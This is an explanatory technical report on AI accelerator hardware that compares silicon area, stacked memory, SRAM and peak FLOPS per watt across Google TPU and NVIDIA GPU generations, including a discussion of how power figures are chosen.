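# How the silicon in AI accelerators has grown relative to their power: multi-die packages, stacked memory, on-chip SRAM and specialised cores

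## What is inside an AI accelerator, and what does "content per watt" measure?

An AI accelerator is a packaged chip used mainly for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best-known examples are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Companies run tens of thousands of them in data centres to train AI models and answer users' requests. Most new generations have contained more silicon and memory than the last, and have drawn more electricity. Content per watt is what goes into one accelerator divided by the power it needs. Since a data centre has a limited supply of electricity, this ratio determines how much hardware it can run. "Content" can mean square millimetres, gigabytes or dollars, and "power" can mean the chip's own draw or its share of the whole building's. Whether the ratio rises or falls over time can depend on which measures are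 used.

### The parts of one package

Rubin, NVIDIA's current data-centre GPU, is a useful example. At the start of December 2026, NVIDIA was shipping more than 1,000 racks of 72 GPUs a month, according to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*. Each GPU is a package that NVIDIA sells and cools as a unit. The package contains several dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer), the wiring between them and a carrier underneath.

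The arithmetic happens on two logic dies, which together hold 336 billion transistors, according to NVIDIA. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) puts each die at around 800 mm². That is close to the reticle limit of about 858 mm², the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once. A fast link joins the dies so that software can treat them as one GPU. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors* reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, makes them on its N3P process node. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and newer nodes generally fit more transistors into each square millimetre.

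HWCooling infers from photographs that Rubin's connections to the outside world sit on separate, smaller dies, so "two dies" probably means two compute dies. Some of the silicon also goes unused. Rubin has 224 streaming multiprocessors, the repeated blocks that do the computing, but HWCooling counts 124 on the image of each die, or 248 in all. NVIDIA apparently switches off about a tenth of them so that it can still sell dies with small defects. The disabled blocks still count towards the silicon area but don't add to speed.

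Each multiprocessor contains four matrix units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores. A matrix unit multiplies whole blocks of numbers in one instruction, whereas an ordinary processor core handles numbers one at a time or in short rows. Google's equivalent is the MXU. Vector units alongside the matrix units do element-by-element work, and many TPUs also have a few small specialised processors, such as the SparseCore, which handles irregular memory lookups.

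The logic dies also have their own memory, SRAM, which is fast and close to the arithmetic units. SRAM takes far more area per bit than the DRAM used for main memory, so the dies hold little of it. Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, has 128 MiB of SRAM in its main on-chip store and 192 GiB of DRAM beside the dies, about 1,500 times as much.

That DRAM comes as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of vertical stacks of DRAM dies placed next to the logic. Rubin has eight stacks of twelve dies, 96 in total, holding 288 GB. Most of the package's transistors are in this memory. Wccftech, a hardware news site, gives 2.5 trillion for the HBM, more than seven times the figure for the logic. HBM is fast because its interface is wide. The Stanford CS149 lecture *Mapping AI Applications to the AI Datacenter* (2025) contrasts a 64-bit memory bus on an ordinary processor with a 1,024-bit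 bus for HBM. HBM4, the generation used in Rubin, doubles the width of its predecessor's interface.

An ordinary circuit board cannot carry that many wires in so small a space, so the dies sit on an interposer, a thin layer with very dense wiring. TSMC's method of joining logic and memory this way is called CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. Rubin uses the CoWoS-L variant, according to *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Generation "Rubin" GPU* on WhatPSU, a minor site. The interposer sits on the substrate, a carrier with coarser wiring that brings in power and connects the package to the board. In November 2026 NVIDIA announced agreements with the suppliers Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics to secure more substrates.

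### One matrix multiplication, from memory and back

Most of a neural network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. One matrix usually holds the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, and the other holds activations, the intermediate values for the text or image being processed. The path these numbers take through a chip is easiest to follow on a TPU, whose design *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail.

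Both matrices start in HBM. A copying engine moves a block of each into SRAM and sets a flag when the data has arrived, so the program can continue. The weights then load into the MXU, a grid of simple cells, and the activations stream in from one side. Each cell multiplies the incoming activation by its own weight, adds the product to a running sum from one neighbour and passes the new sum to the next. Finished sums leave at the far edge and go into SRAM. The vector unit then applies the next function, and the copying engine writes the result back to HBM unless the next step can use it straight away.

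Engineers call such a grid a systolic array. It reuses each number many times before the number has to be fetched again. Jouppi (2025) reports in *Architectures for the AI Era* that a 256 × 256 array gets more than 100 uses from each fetch, which cuts the energy overhead of each operation more than tenfold. Data takes much the same route in an NVIDIA GPU, from HBM through SRAM to the tensor cores. The main difference is that a TPU's compiler plans each SRAM transfer in advance, while a GPU also relies on caches, which automatically keep recently used data.

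The usual measure of speed is FLOPS, floating-point operations per second, where one multiplication or one addition counts as an operation. A tera-FLOPS (TFLOPS) is a trillion operations per second, and a peta-FLOPS (PFLOPS) is a thousand times that. A FLOPS figure must be read together with its number format. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its range and a fraction that sets its precision. The old standard, FP32, uses 8 bits for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. FP16 uses 5 and 10, while Google's BF16 uses 8 and 7 because its engineers found that neural networks need range more than precision. Newer chips also support FP8 and FP4, which use eight and four bits in total. In NVFP4, NVIDIA's version of FP4, every 16 values share an eight-bit scale factor, so a value takes about 4.5 bits on average. NVIDIA reports that its accuracy is often within about 1% of FP8's.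 Narrower numbers need less memory and smaller multipliers. Ironwood's peak is 2,307 TFLOPS in BF16 and twice that in FP8, on the same silicon.

Sparsity can also make comparisons misleading. Some chips can skip zeros that fall in a regular pattern, and vendors often quote the higher "sparse" rate. NVIDIA lists 50 PFLOPS of NVFP4 for Rubin and 10 for the previous generation, Blackwell, an apparent fivefold gain. The 50 probably depends on Rubin's compression hardware, while the 10 is probably the dense rate of a complete two-die Blackwell, whose sparse rate is 20. HWCooling suspected instead that the 10 was for half a Blackwell, which seems less likely. Comparing dense rates, the gain is 3.5-fold.

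Peak FLOPS is only one of three limits. *All About Rooflines*, part of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, lists the others as memory bandwidth (how many bytes can move per second) and memory capacity (how many bytes fit). Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of BF16 numbers, for example, takes about 137 billion operations, and HBM must carry at least 101 MB to supply both matrices and store the result. At Ironwood's peak rates, the arithmetic takes 60 microseconds and the transfers take 14, so the matrix units are the bottleneck. If one matrix is reduced to a single row, the arithmetic takes only 0.015 microseconds, but moving the other matrix from HBM still takes 4.6, so the matrix units are busy about 0.3% of the time.

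The two cases correspond to the two phases of inference, the running of a finished model. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once, using large multiplications that reuse each weight many times. In decode, it writes the answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and with a single user, each weight read from HBM is used for only one token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) therefore classes prefill as compute-bound and decode as memory-bound. Serving many users together allows each weight fetched to be used for all of them, but the chip must still fetch a separate KV cache, the stored record of the conversation so far, for each user.

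Their figures for LLaMA-3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, illustrate the difference between capacity and bandwidth. In FP16 the weights take 140 GB, and a KV cache for 128,000 tokens would add 43 GB. Rubin has the capacity to hold both in its 288 GB of memory. But generating each token requires reading both once, which takes about 8 milliseconds at Rubin's bandwidth of 22 TB/s. One user can therefore get at most about 120 tokens per second, however many FLOPS the chip has.

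Training runs large batches of data forwards through the model, then works backwards to adjust each weight. It is more like prefill, but with heavy traffic between chips. Training and serving now differ enough that Google split its eighth TPU generation into two chips in 2026. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) lists 12.6 PFLOPS of FP4 for the training chip, TPU 8t, and 10.1 for the serving chip, TPU 8i. The serving chip has three times the SRAM (384 MB against 128 MB), a third more HBM and about a third more bandwidth. Which chip has more "content" therefore depends on whether one counts compute or memory.

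### Why power became the denominator

Chip buyers used to judge hardware mainly by performance per total cost of ownership (TCO), meaning useful work divided by the machine's lifetime cost, including electricity. Jouppi and colleagues, who design Google's TPUs, write that now "performance per Watt is more highly regarded than performance per TCO" because electricity for new data centres has become hard to secure.

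Content per watt matters because a site's power is limited. Its grid connection has a certain size, and in many designs its power allocation is largely fixed, as NVIDIA notes in its planning documents for data centres. Computers, power conversion and cooling all share that power. If the site has *P* watts, and each accelerator needs *p* watts and contains an amount *c* of something, such as memory, the site can run *P*/*p* accelerators, which together contain *P* × (*c*/*p*) of it. The ratio *c*/*p* is content per watt. The owner cannot easily change *P* but can choose which accelerators to install. At 4 kW per accelerator, a 100-megawatt site can run 25,000 of them. If the next model needs 5 kW, the site can run 20,000, and its total memory grows only if each new accelerator has over 25% more than the old one.

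Chip makers have an interest in this framing because it makes each new product look good, but their products do reflect it. Google's forthcoming TPU 8i Max fits twice the silicon of TPU 8i into the same rack space, and Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* advertises more computing power "per square foot and per watt". Cost still matters, too. When the research firm SemiAnalysis compared Google's Ironwood TPU with NVIDIA's GPUs, Ironwood trailed on raw performance over most of the range, but its lower hourly cost made up for much of the gap.

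Other inputs besides electricity are also scarce. Patel and Singh cite the International Energy Agency for a shortage of HBM that began in 2025 and should last at least until the end of 2027. In a given quarter, the industry may run short of memory or packaging before it runs short of power. Dividing by watts makes most sense for the owner of one site with a signed grid contract, because power is the limit that takes longest to raise by spending more money.

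### Three families of measure

Content can be measured physically, functionally or in money. Physical content is what one could count or measure with the package open, such as dies, area in square millimetres and transistors. Functional content is what the parts can do or hold, such as gigabytes of HBM, terabytes per second of bandwidth, megabytes of SRAM and FLOPS in a stated format. The monetary measure is usually the purchase price, which gives capital cost per watt.

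An accelerator's chip power can grow faster than its total power, which includes its share of everything around it. In an invented example, an old accelerator has a chip power of 1,000 W and a total of 1,800 W, while a new one has 2,500 W and 3,400 W. Chip power has grown 2.5 times, but total power only about 1.9 times.

| Content | Old chip | New chip | Change per watt of chip power | Change per watt of all-in power |
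|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic silicon | 800 mm² | 1,600 mm² | −20% | +6% |
| HBM capacity | 100 GB | 300 GB | +20% | +59% |
| SRAM | 100 MB | 150 MB | −40% | −21% |
| Peak FP8 rate | 2 PFLOPS | 10 PFLOPS | +100% | +165% |
| Price | $20,000 | $50,000 | 0% | +32% |

Although everything in the new chip has grown, it has a fifth less silicon per watt than the old one. It still doubles FLOPS per watt, because each square millimetre does 2.5 times the arithmetic (2.5 × 0.8 = 2). Rising performance per watt therefore does not by itself show that more silicon goes into each watt.

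A chip's content per watt can rise by one measure and fall by another. Blackwell Ultra, a 2025 revision of Blackwell, has the same 208 billion transistors, but its maximum power rose from 1,200 to 1,400 W, so transistors per watt fell by 14%. FP8 FLOPS did not change either, so they fell by the same proportion per watt. HBM capacity and dense FP4 FLOPS each rose by 50%, or 29% per watt. SemiAnalysis thinks NVIDIA made room for the extra FP4 arithmetic by removing units for higher-precision formats.

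### Which watts?

The denominator used most often in content per watt is thermal design power (TDP), the heat in watts that a chip's cooling must be able to remove. TDP is easy to find for most chips and excludes the equipment around them. But it is a planning figure, and NVIDIA's documents state that it does not predict the power a real workload will draw. The alternative is all-in power, which adds each accelerator's share of host processors, networking, cooling and conversion losses. All-in power is what counts against the grid connection's capacity, but it depends on the building, the climate and the accounting method.

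The power figure for a Rubin GPU depends heavily on what is counted. HWCooling wrote that NVIDIA does not disclose the chip's power. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* puts it at 2.3 kW, up from an earlier 1.8 kW. NVIDIA does give a maximum of 227 kW for a rack of 72 GPUs, or 3.15 kW per GPU including processors and switches. NVIDIA also estimates that roughly 30% of a typical AI data centre's power goes to conversion, distribution and cooling before it reaches the GPUs. Adding that share to the rack figure gives about 4.5 kW per GPU. This is probably somewhat too high, because part of the conversion takes place inside the rack and is therefore counted twice.

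| Power figure for one Rubin GPU | kW | HBM per kW | Logic silicon per W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip TDP, earlier report | 1.8 | 160 GB | 0.89 mm² |
| Chip TDP, later report | 2.3 | 125 GB | 0.70 mm² |
| Share of rack TDP | 3.15 | 91 GB | 0.51 mm² |
| Share of site power, with 30% overhead | 4.5 | 64 GB | 0.36 mm² |

The package is the same in every row. Between the top two, a higher power rating alone takes 22% off every physical measure.

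A comparison between generations avoids this problem only if overhead power grows in proportion to chip power. In the invented example, chip power rose 2.5-fold but all-in power rose only 1.9-fold, so silicon per watt fell when measured against chip power and rose slightly when measured against all-in power. Using TDP for one generation and rack power for the next can produce almost any trend. Performance per watt also varies with the workload. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025), in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, list batch size, sequence length, number format and sparsity among the factors that affect it, and ask researchers to report the power of the full platform. Google's own chart of TPU progress divides peak FLOPS by TDP, although its engineers would prefer to divide measured work by measured power.

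Operators can also change the all-in figure without changing the chips. NVIDIA's GPUs have one setting for maximum speed and another, with a lower power cap, for the most work per watt. The company also sells a scheme that combines warmer cooling water with software that shifts unused power between racks, and says it lets a site run up to 40% more GPUs on the same power connection. A site that achieved the full 40% would have 40% more silicon, memory and capital cost per watt of site power.

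## How much has content per watt grown from one generation to the next?

Between 2017 and 2025, HBM per watt in Google's training TPUs grew to about 3.5 times its earlier level and peak BF16 FLOPS per watt to about 15 times, but on-chip SRAM per watt rose only about 17%. In NVIDIA's GPUs, logic area per watt fell by more than half over the same years, and memory per watt has hardly changed since 2020. Rubin has less of both per watt than its predecessor, Blackwell Ultra. These ratios all use TDP or the maker's maximum power rating, because very few measured power figures exist.

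### Five generations of TPU

Jouppi and colleagues tabulate the five TPUs that Google built for training: v2 (2017), v3 (2018), v4 (2021), v5p (2023) and Ironwood (2025). They leave out the chips meant mainly for inference, such as the sixth-generation Trillium.

The table gives the TDP of a whole pod, the group of TPUs that Google's dedicated links join into one supercomputer, as a multiple of the TPU v2 pod's TDP rather than in watts. It also lists the number of TPUs in each pod, so we can calculate the relative power per TPU. An Ironwood pod has 123 times the TDP of a v2 pod and 36 times as many chips (9,216 against 256), so each Ironwood needs about 3.4 times the power of a TPU v2 (123/36).

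HBM capacity per TPU rose 12-fold, from 16 to 192 GiB, while power rose 3.4-fold, so capacity per watt rose 3.5-fold. The other per-watt ratios are calculated the same way.

| Relative to TPU v2 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5p | Ironwood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power per TPU | 1 | 1.4 | 1.25 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| HBM capacity per watt | 1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| HBM bandwidth per watt | 1 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
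| On-chip SRAM per watt | 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Chip-to-chip link bandwidth per watt | 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Peak BF16 FLOPS per watt | 1 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 15 |
| Peak FLOPS per watt, counting FP8 where available | 1 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 29 |

Most of the gain in memory came with v5p, which had three times the HBM and four times the SRAM of v4 for about one and a half times the power. Ironwood then doubled the HBM but needed almost 80% more power, so HBM per watt rose by only 12%. Its SRAM stayed at 128 MiB, partly because SRAM density has improved more slowly than logic density. SRAM per watt therefore fell by 44% from v5p, though it was still slightly higher than in v2.

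The paper's headline gain of about 30 times compares BF16 on TPU v2 with FP8 on Ironwood, and the narrower format doubles the figure. The gain also depends on the baseline. From v5p to Ironwood it is 5.6-fold with FP8 and 2.8-fold with BF16, but Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy (2025) advertised a doubling over the "previous generation", presumably Trillium, in *Ironwood*, their slides for the Hot Chips conference.

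Every row is uncertain because Jouppi and colleagues do not specify whether pod TDP includes the host processors. A host serves four TPUs in every generation except v3, where it serves eight, so v3 may look slightly better than it should. If pod TDP includes hosts, and host power per TPU grew more slowly than the chips' own power, then chip power has risen by more than 3.4 times since v2, and all the Ironwood ratios would be lower when measured against chip TDP.

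### More silicon or denser silicon?

HBM capacity grew 12-fold from TPU v2 to Ironwood, through both more dies and denser ones. Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy show eight HBM stacks on Ironwood, each eight dies high, which makes 64 DRAM dies of 3 GiB each. TPU v2 used an older standard, HBM2. At 1 GiB per die, a typical density for the time, its 16 GiB would have needed 16 dies. Ironwood therefore has four times as many dies, each holding three times as much.

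The number of DRAM dies grew fourfold while power grew 3.4-fold, so there are about 1.2 times as many dies per watt. Nearly all of the 3.5-fold gain in memory per watt came from denser memory. If v5p's dies held 2 GiB each, it had 48 of them, and dies per watt fell by a quarter in the last step, from v5p to Ironwood.

Counting stacks is less reliable, because the paper contradicts itself about TPU v2. Its table lists two stacks, but its text mentions four. Four is more likely, because the table gives v2 a bandwidth of 700 GB/s. Two stacks would have had to deliver 350 GB/s each, and TPU v4 got only 300 GB/s from each of its HBM2 stacks four years later. The number of dies is 16 either way, but stacks per watt fell by 41% if v2 had four stacks and rose by 17% if it had two.

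Google's paper gives no die areas, but the reticle limit of 858 mm² per die allows a rough bound on logic silicon. Ironwood, the first TPU with two compute dies, can have at most 1,716 mm² of compute-die area. Its power is 3.4 times that of TPU v2, so it has more compute-die area per watt only if v2's single die was smaller than about 500 mm². Compared with v5p, though, Ironwood has twice as many compute dies and 79% more power, so its logic area per watt is probably a little higher.

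Arithmetic throughput grew because the chips had more multipliers and ran them faster. TPU v2 had two matrix units of 128 × 128 cells, or 32,768 multipliers, and its 46 TFLOPS imply a clock of 0.7 GHz. TPU v5p had four times as many multipliers and a clock of about 1.75 GHz, which account for its tenfold higher throughput.

For Ironwood, the table lists four 256 × 256 units for BF16, but these would have to run at an implausible 4.4 GHz to reach the stated 2,307 TFLOPS. The FP8 entries imply 2.2 GHz, so the true number of BF16 units is probably eight. If so, the 50-fold rise in BF16 FLOPS since v2 comes from 16 times as many multipliers and a clock about three times as fast.

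### The eighth generation

ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), an account of Google's own talk, reports that Google's newest training chip, TPU 8t, has six HBM stacks and its newest serving chip, TPU 8i, has eight. Some press reports in April had these the other way round. The chips' memory capacities support the talk, because the 8t's 216 GB divides into six stacks of 36 GB and the 8i's 288 GB into eight. Rubin's stacks are the same size.

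| Compared with Ironwood | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| HBM stacks | 6 against 8 | 8 against 8 |
| HBM capacity | +12.5% | +50% |
| HBM bandwidth | −11% | +18% |
| On-chip SRAM | no change | 3 times |

TPU 8t is the first training TPU in the series to have fewer stacks and less memory bandwidth than its predecessor. It still holds slightly more data because its stacks are taller. At 3 GB per die, TPU 8t has 72 DRAM dies and TPU 8i has 96.

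Neither Gupta and Mugazambi nor ServeTheHome gives a power figure for TPU 8t or TPU 8i, so these sources aren't enough to calculate either chip's content per watt. The changes in content do show how much power each chip could draw before its content per watt fell below Ironwood's. TPU 8t has more HBM capacity per watt only if it draws less than 12.5% more power than Ironwood. It has more bandwidth per watt only if it draws at least 11% less, which seems unlikely for a chip with a much higher peak rate. TPU 8i could draw almost 50% more power than Ironwood and still have more HBM capacity per watt.

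Google claims up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt for both chips. If that compares TPU 8t's 12.6 PFLOPS of FP4 with Ironwood's 4.6 PFLOPS of FP8, performance rose 2.7-fold and power about 1.4-fold. TPU 8t's HBM capacity per watt would then be about 18% lower than Ironwood's, and its bandwidth per watt about 35% lower. These estimates depend on a guess about how Google measured performance. ServeTheHome reports that Google tied the doubling to training in mixed formats, where the speed-up would be smaller and the implied power therefore lower.

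### NVIDIA from V100 to Rubin

NVIDIA publishes power ratings for most of its GPUs, so the same comparison can use actual watts. The table below covers its main data-centre GPUs since 2017. H100 and H200 belong to the Hopper generation and use the same logic die.

| GPU | Compute-die area | Transistors | HBM | HBM bandwidth | Dense 16-bit rate | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 815 mm² | 21 billion | 16 GB | 0.9 TB/s | 0.125 PFLOPS | 300 W |
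| A100 (2020) | 826 mm² | 54 billion | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 0.31 PFLOPS | 400 W |
| H100 (2022) | 814 mm² | 80 billion | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 1.0 PFLOPS | 700 W |
| H200 (2024) | 814 mm² | 80 billion | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 1.0 PFLOPS | 700 W |
| Blackwell (2024) | about 1,600 mm² | 208 billion | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 2.5 PFLOPS | 1,200 W |
| Blackwell Ultra (2025) | about 1,600 mm² | 208 billion | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 2.5 PFLOPS | 1,400 W |
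| Rubin (2026) | about 1,600 mm² | 336 billion | 288 GB | 19.2–22 TB/s | 4.0 PFLOPS | 1,800–2,300 W |

The areas up to H200 come from NVIDIA's architecture papers. NVIDIA says only that every version of Blackwell has two reticle-limited dies, so 1,600 mm² is an estimate, as is the same figure for Rubin. The 16-bit format is FP16 for V100. For the other chips it is FP16 or BF16, which run at the same rate.

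Rubin has two power figures because the operator can choose between them. *Vera Rubin*, a SemiAnalysis report by Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), describes 1,800 W and 2,300 W as default profiles of the same chip, selected in software. It reports that the lower setting gives the most work per watt, while the higher one raises the rack's power by 20% but its performance by less. A chip's power rating is also partly a commercial choice. Tom's Hardware relayed a report by the investment bank KeyBanc that NVIDIA raised Rubin's rating to make it markedly faster than AMD's rival MI455X, which is expected to run at about 1.7 kW.

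Rubin's bandwidth is also uncertain. NVIDIA gave it as "up to 22 TB/s" in July 2026, but its product page listed 19.2 TB/s by October. Chu and colleagues had predicted in February that early units would be closer to 20 TB/s, because the memory makers were struggling to reach the speed NVIDIA had asked for.

| GPU | Logic area, mm²/W | Transistors, millions/W | HBM, GB/kW | HBM bandwidth, GB/s per W | Dense 16-bit TFLOPS/W |
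|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2.7 | 70 | 53 | 3.0 | 0.42 |
| A100 | 2.1 | 136 | 200 | 5.1 | 0.78 |
| H100 | 1.2 | 114 | 114 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| H200 | 1.2 | 114 | 201 | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| Blackwell | 1.3 | 173 | 160 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 1.1 | 149 | 206 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Rubin at 1.8 kW | 0.89 | 187 | 160 | 10.7–12.2 | at most 2.2 |
| Rubin at 2.3 kW | 0.70 | 146 | 125 | 8.3–9.6 | 1.7 |

Logic area per watt fell by 67% or 74% from V100 to Rubin, depending on the power setting. V100 was already close to the reticle limit, so the die could not get any bigger over the next two generations, while power more than doubled. Blackwell interrupted the fall by adding a second die, which doubled the area while power rose by only 71%. Rubin then kept two dies of about the same size and raised power again.

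These figures slightly understate Rubin's logic area because they leave out the small chiplets that hold its external connections. At 2.3 kW, Rubin would match Blackwell Ultra's logic area per watt only if those chiplets covered about 1,000 mm², which is more than a full-sized compute die. At 1.8 kW, they would still need to cover around 460 mm².

Memory capacity per watt peaked before Rubin, but only about 3% above its 2020 level. A100 had 200 GB per kilowatt in 2020, H200 had 201 and Blackwell Ultra had 206. The ratio was lower for H100 and the first Blackwell because their power had grown faster than their memory, and NVIDIA then restored it by fitting bigger stacks to much the same processor. Rubin has the same 288 GB as Blackwell Ultra, so its capacity per watt is lower under any power figure above Blackwell Ultra's.

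Blackwell Ultra and Rubin each have 96 DRAM dies. At maximum power, that is 69 dies per kilowatt for Blackwell Ultra and 42 for Rubin.

Each watt now supports less memory capacity for holding a large model, but more bandwidth for reading it quickly. Even with the lower bandwidth figure and the higher power figure, Rubin has 8.3 GB/s per watt, more than any earlier GPU in the table.

Perhaps the most surprising result is in the 16-bit column, where FLOPS per watt were highest on the first Blackwell and have slipped since. Rubin might do slightly better at 1.8 kW, but 2.2 TFLOPS per watt is an upper limit because the chip probably cannot hold its peak clock at that power. Chu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA doubled the width of Rubin's tensor cores only for FP8 and FP4. Dense FP8 FLOPS per watt therefore doubled, from 3.6 TFLOPS on Blackwell Ultra to 7.6 on Rubin at 2.3 kW. Rubin's dense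 FP4 rate is 3.5 times Blackwell's because it has 1.4 times as many multiprocessors, tensor cores twice as wide and a clock 25% faster.

All these ratios use chip power. According to NVIDIA's product page, a 100-megawatt site can run 40,000 Rubins under the company's power-sharing scheme, which works out to 2.5 kW of site power per GPU and 115 GB of HBM per kilowatt. Because 2.5 kW is less than a Rubin's 3.15 kW share of the rack's maximum power, the GPUs at such a site must run well below their top rating. Calculating a trend in site power would require the same figure for Blackwell Ultra, run in the same way.

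### A longer record: 102 GPUs since 2007

Seven flagship chips are a small sample. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) collected specifications for 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each measure over time, then used its slope to calculate a constant yearly growth rate and a doubling time. They repeated this for 18 GPUs that had the highest performance in their year and a known launch price.

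| Growth per year | All 102 GPUs | Top GPU of each year |
|---|---|---|
| Peak dense FP16 FLOPS | 62.3% | 68.7% |
| Memory capacity | 23.4% | 29.8% |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| Launch price | 14.8% | 22.7% |
| TDP | 4.6% | 8.6% |

Across all the GPUs, FP16 performance doubled every 1.43 years, while memory capacity took more than three years to double. Memory capacity grew slowly partly because many cards used GDDR, the cheaper memory found in gaming GPUs. Among GPUs with HBM, which NVIDIA adopted in 2016, capacity grew by 31.8% a year and bandwidth by 26.8%.

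For the top GPUs, dividing yearly growth in FP16 FLOPS by growth in power gives 1.687/1.086 = 1.553, consistent with the study's reported growth of 55.4% a year in FP16 FLOPS per watt. Memory bandwidth per watt grew by 19.4% a year, and the table implies almost the same for capacity. The TPU figures from v2 to Ironwood work out to yearly per-watt growth of 40% for BF16 FLOPS, 17% for HBM capacity and 15% for HBM bandwidth. Memory per watt therefore grew at fairly similar rates in the two companies' chips, although the start dates and definitions of power differ.

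Based on the price row, launch price per watt of TDP, a rough measure of content in money, rose by about 13% a year for the top GPUs (1.227/1.086). The prices are weak evidence because NVIDIA rarely publishes them, large customers negotiate their own, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found none for about a third of the 102 GPUs.

Memory per watt also grew unevenly, with most of the growth coming before 2020. The first GPU in the study, the Tesla C870 of 2007, had 1.5 GB of memory and a TDP of 171 W, or about 9 GB per kilowatt. The A100 reached 200 GB per kilowatt in 2020, a 23-fold rise in 13 years. Over the next five years the figure rose by 3%, based on the 288 GB and 1,400 W that NVIDIA gives for Blackwell Ultra. Del Sozzo and colleagues instead use the 270 GB and 1,100 W of a version sold in eight-GPU servers, which makes the rise 23%. Even that is only about 4% a year, compared with a long-run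 rate of nearly 20%.

Power, by contrast, has grown faster recently than over the long run. In the full set, the year of release explains only 16% of the variation in TDP. An ordinary expansion card is limited to about 300 W, and 60 of the 102 GPUs are rated between 200 and 300 W. Flagships now exceed that limit, with maximum power rising from 300 W for V100 to 1,400 W for Blackwell Ultra. That is about 21% a year, compared with 8.6% in the study's trend for top GPUs. Recent generations are therefore a better guide than the 18-year average to how much content chips now have per watt.

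Other estimates of GPU progress differ mostly in what they count. "Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive, is the claim that AI performance grew 1,000-fold between 2016 and 2024, or 138% a year. It compares 19 TFLOPS of FP16 on an older GPU with 20,000 TFLOPS of sparse FP4 on Blackwell. Del Sozzo and colleagues put Blackwell's dense FP16 performance at 2,250 TFLOPS, which makes the gain about 118-fold. The remaining factor of nine comes from narrower number formats and sparsity.

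Epoch AI, a research organisation, found slower growth, at 36% a year for FP16. It included about 170 devices from several makers and tracked tensor cores separately from ordinary cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine the two, arguing that they compete for the same area on the chip. Combining them makes more sense for a buyer who wants the fastest available way to multiply matrices, but it makes the single jump from the arrival of tensor cores in 2017 look like part of a steady trend.

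The study and all the tables above divide peak FLOPS by TDP, which overstates how much arithmetic a GPU does per watt over hours of work. NVIDIA calculates peak FLOPS at the boost clock, a speed the chip can hold only briefly before it exceeds its TDP. Memory capacity and die area per watt don't have this problem because they don't depend on clock speed.

### Which measures rose and which fell

In the table below, changes of less than 5% count as level, and Rubin's figures assume a power of 2.3 kW. At 1.8 kW, Rubin would have 26% more transistors per watt than Blackwell Ultra, but its logic area, DRAM dies and HBM capacity per watt would each still be 22% lower. The TPU columns use pod TDP and the NVIDIA columns use chip power.

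| Content per watt | TPU v2 to Ironwood | TPU v5p to Ironwood | V100 to Rubin | Blackwell Ultra to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic area | Probably fell | Probably rose slightly | Fell 74% | Fell 39% |
| Transistors | Unknown | Unknown | Rose 2.1× | Level |
| DRAM dies | Rose 1.2× | Fell 25% | Fell 22% | Fell 39% |
| HBM capacity | Rose 3.5× | Rose 12% | Rose 2.3× | Fell 39% |
| HBM bandwidth | Rose 3.1× | Rose 48% | Rose 2.8–3.2× | Rose 46–67% |
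| On-chip SRAM | Rose 1.2× | Fell 44% | Not compared | Not compared |
| Chip-to-chip link bandwidth | Fell 29% | Fell 44% | Not compared | Not compared |
| Peak dense 16-bit FLOPS | Rose 15× | Rose 2.8× | Rose 4.2× | Level |
| Peak dense FLOPS in each chip's fastest format | Rose 29× (BF16 to FP8) | Rose 5.6× (BF16 to FP8) | Rose 37× (FP16 to FP4) | Rose 42% (FP4) |

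## What decides how much silicon one watt can feed?

The power that a square millimetre of silicon draws depends mainly on its supply voltage, its clock speed and how much of it is working at once. Designers can adjust all three within limits, so similar dies can run on very different amounts of power. At a lower voltage, a watt powers more silicon and usually supports more arithmetic, but each die is slower, so the buyer needs more dies for the same work. Logic also shares the package's power with memory, which can take a third or more of the total.

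### Switching power and leakage

A digital circuit uses energy mainly when its wires and transistors change between 0 and 1. Each of them has some capacitance, which means it stores charge when its voltage rises. Raising a capacitance *C* to a voltage *V* and letting it fall back turns an energy of *C* × *V*² into heat. For a whole die, the switching power is

*P* = *α* × *C* × *V*² × *f*

where *C* is the die's total capacitance, *f* is the clock frequency and *α* is the activity, the fraction of the capacitance that goes through this cycle on each clock tick. Doubling the clock doubles the power, while doubling the voltage quadruples it. The two usually rise together, because transistors need a higher voltage to switch faster.

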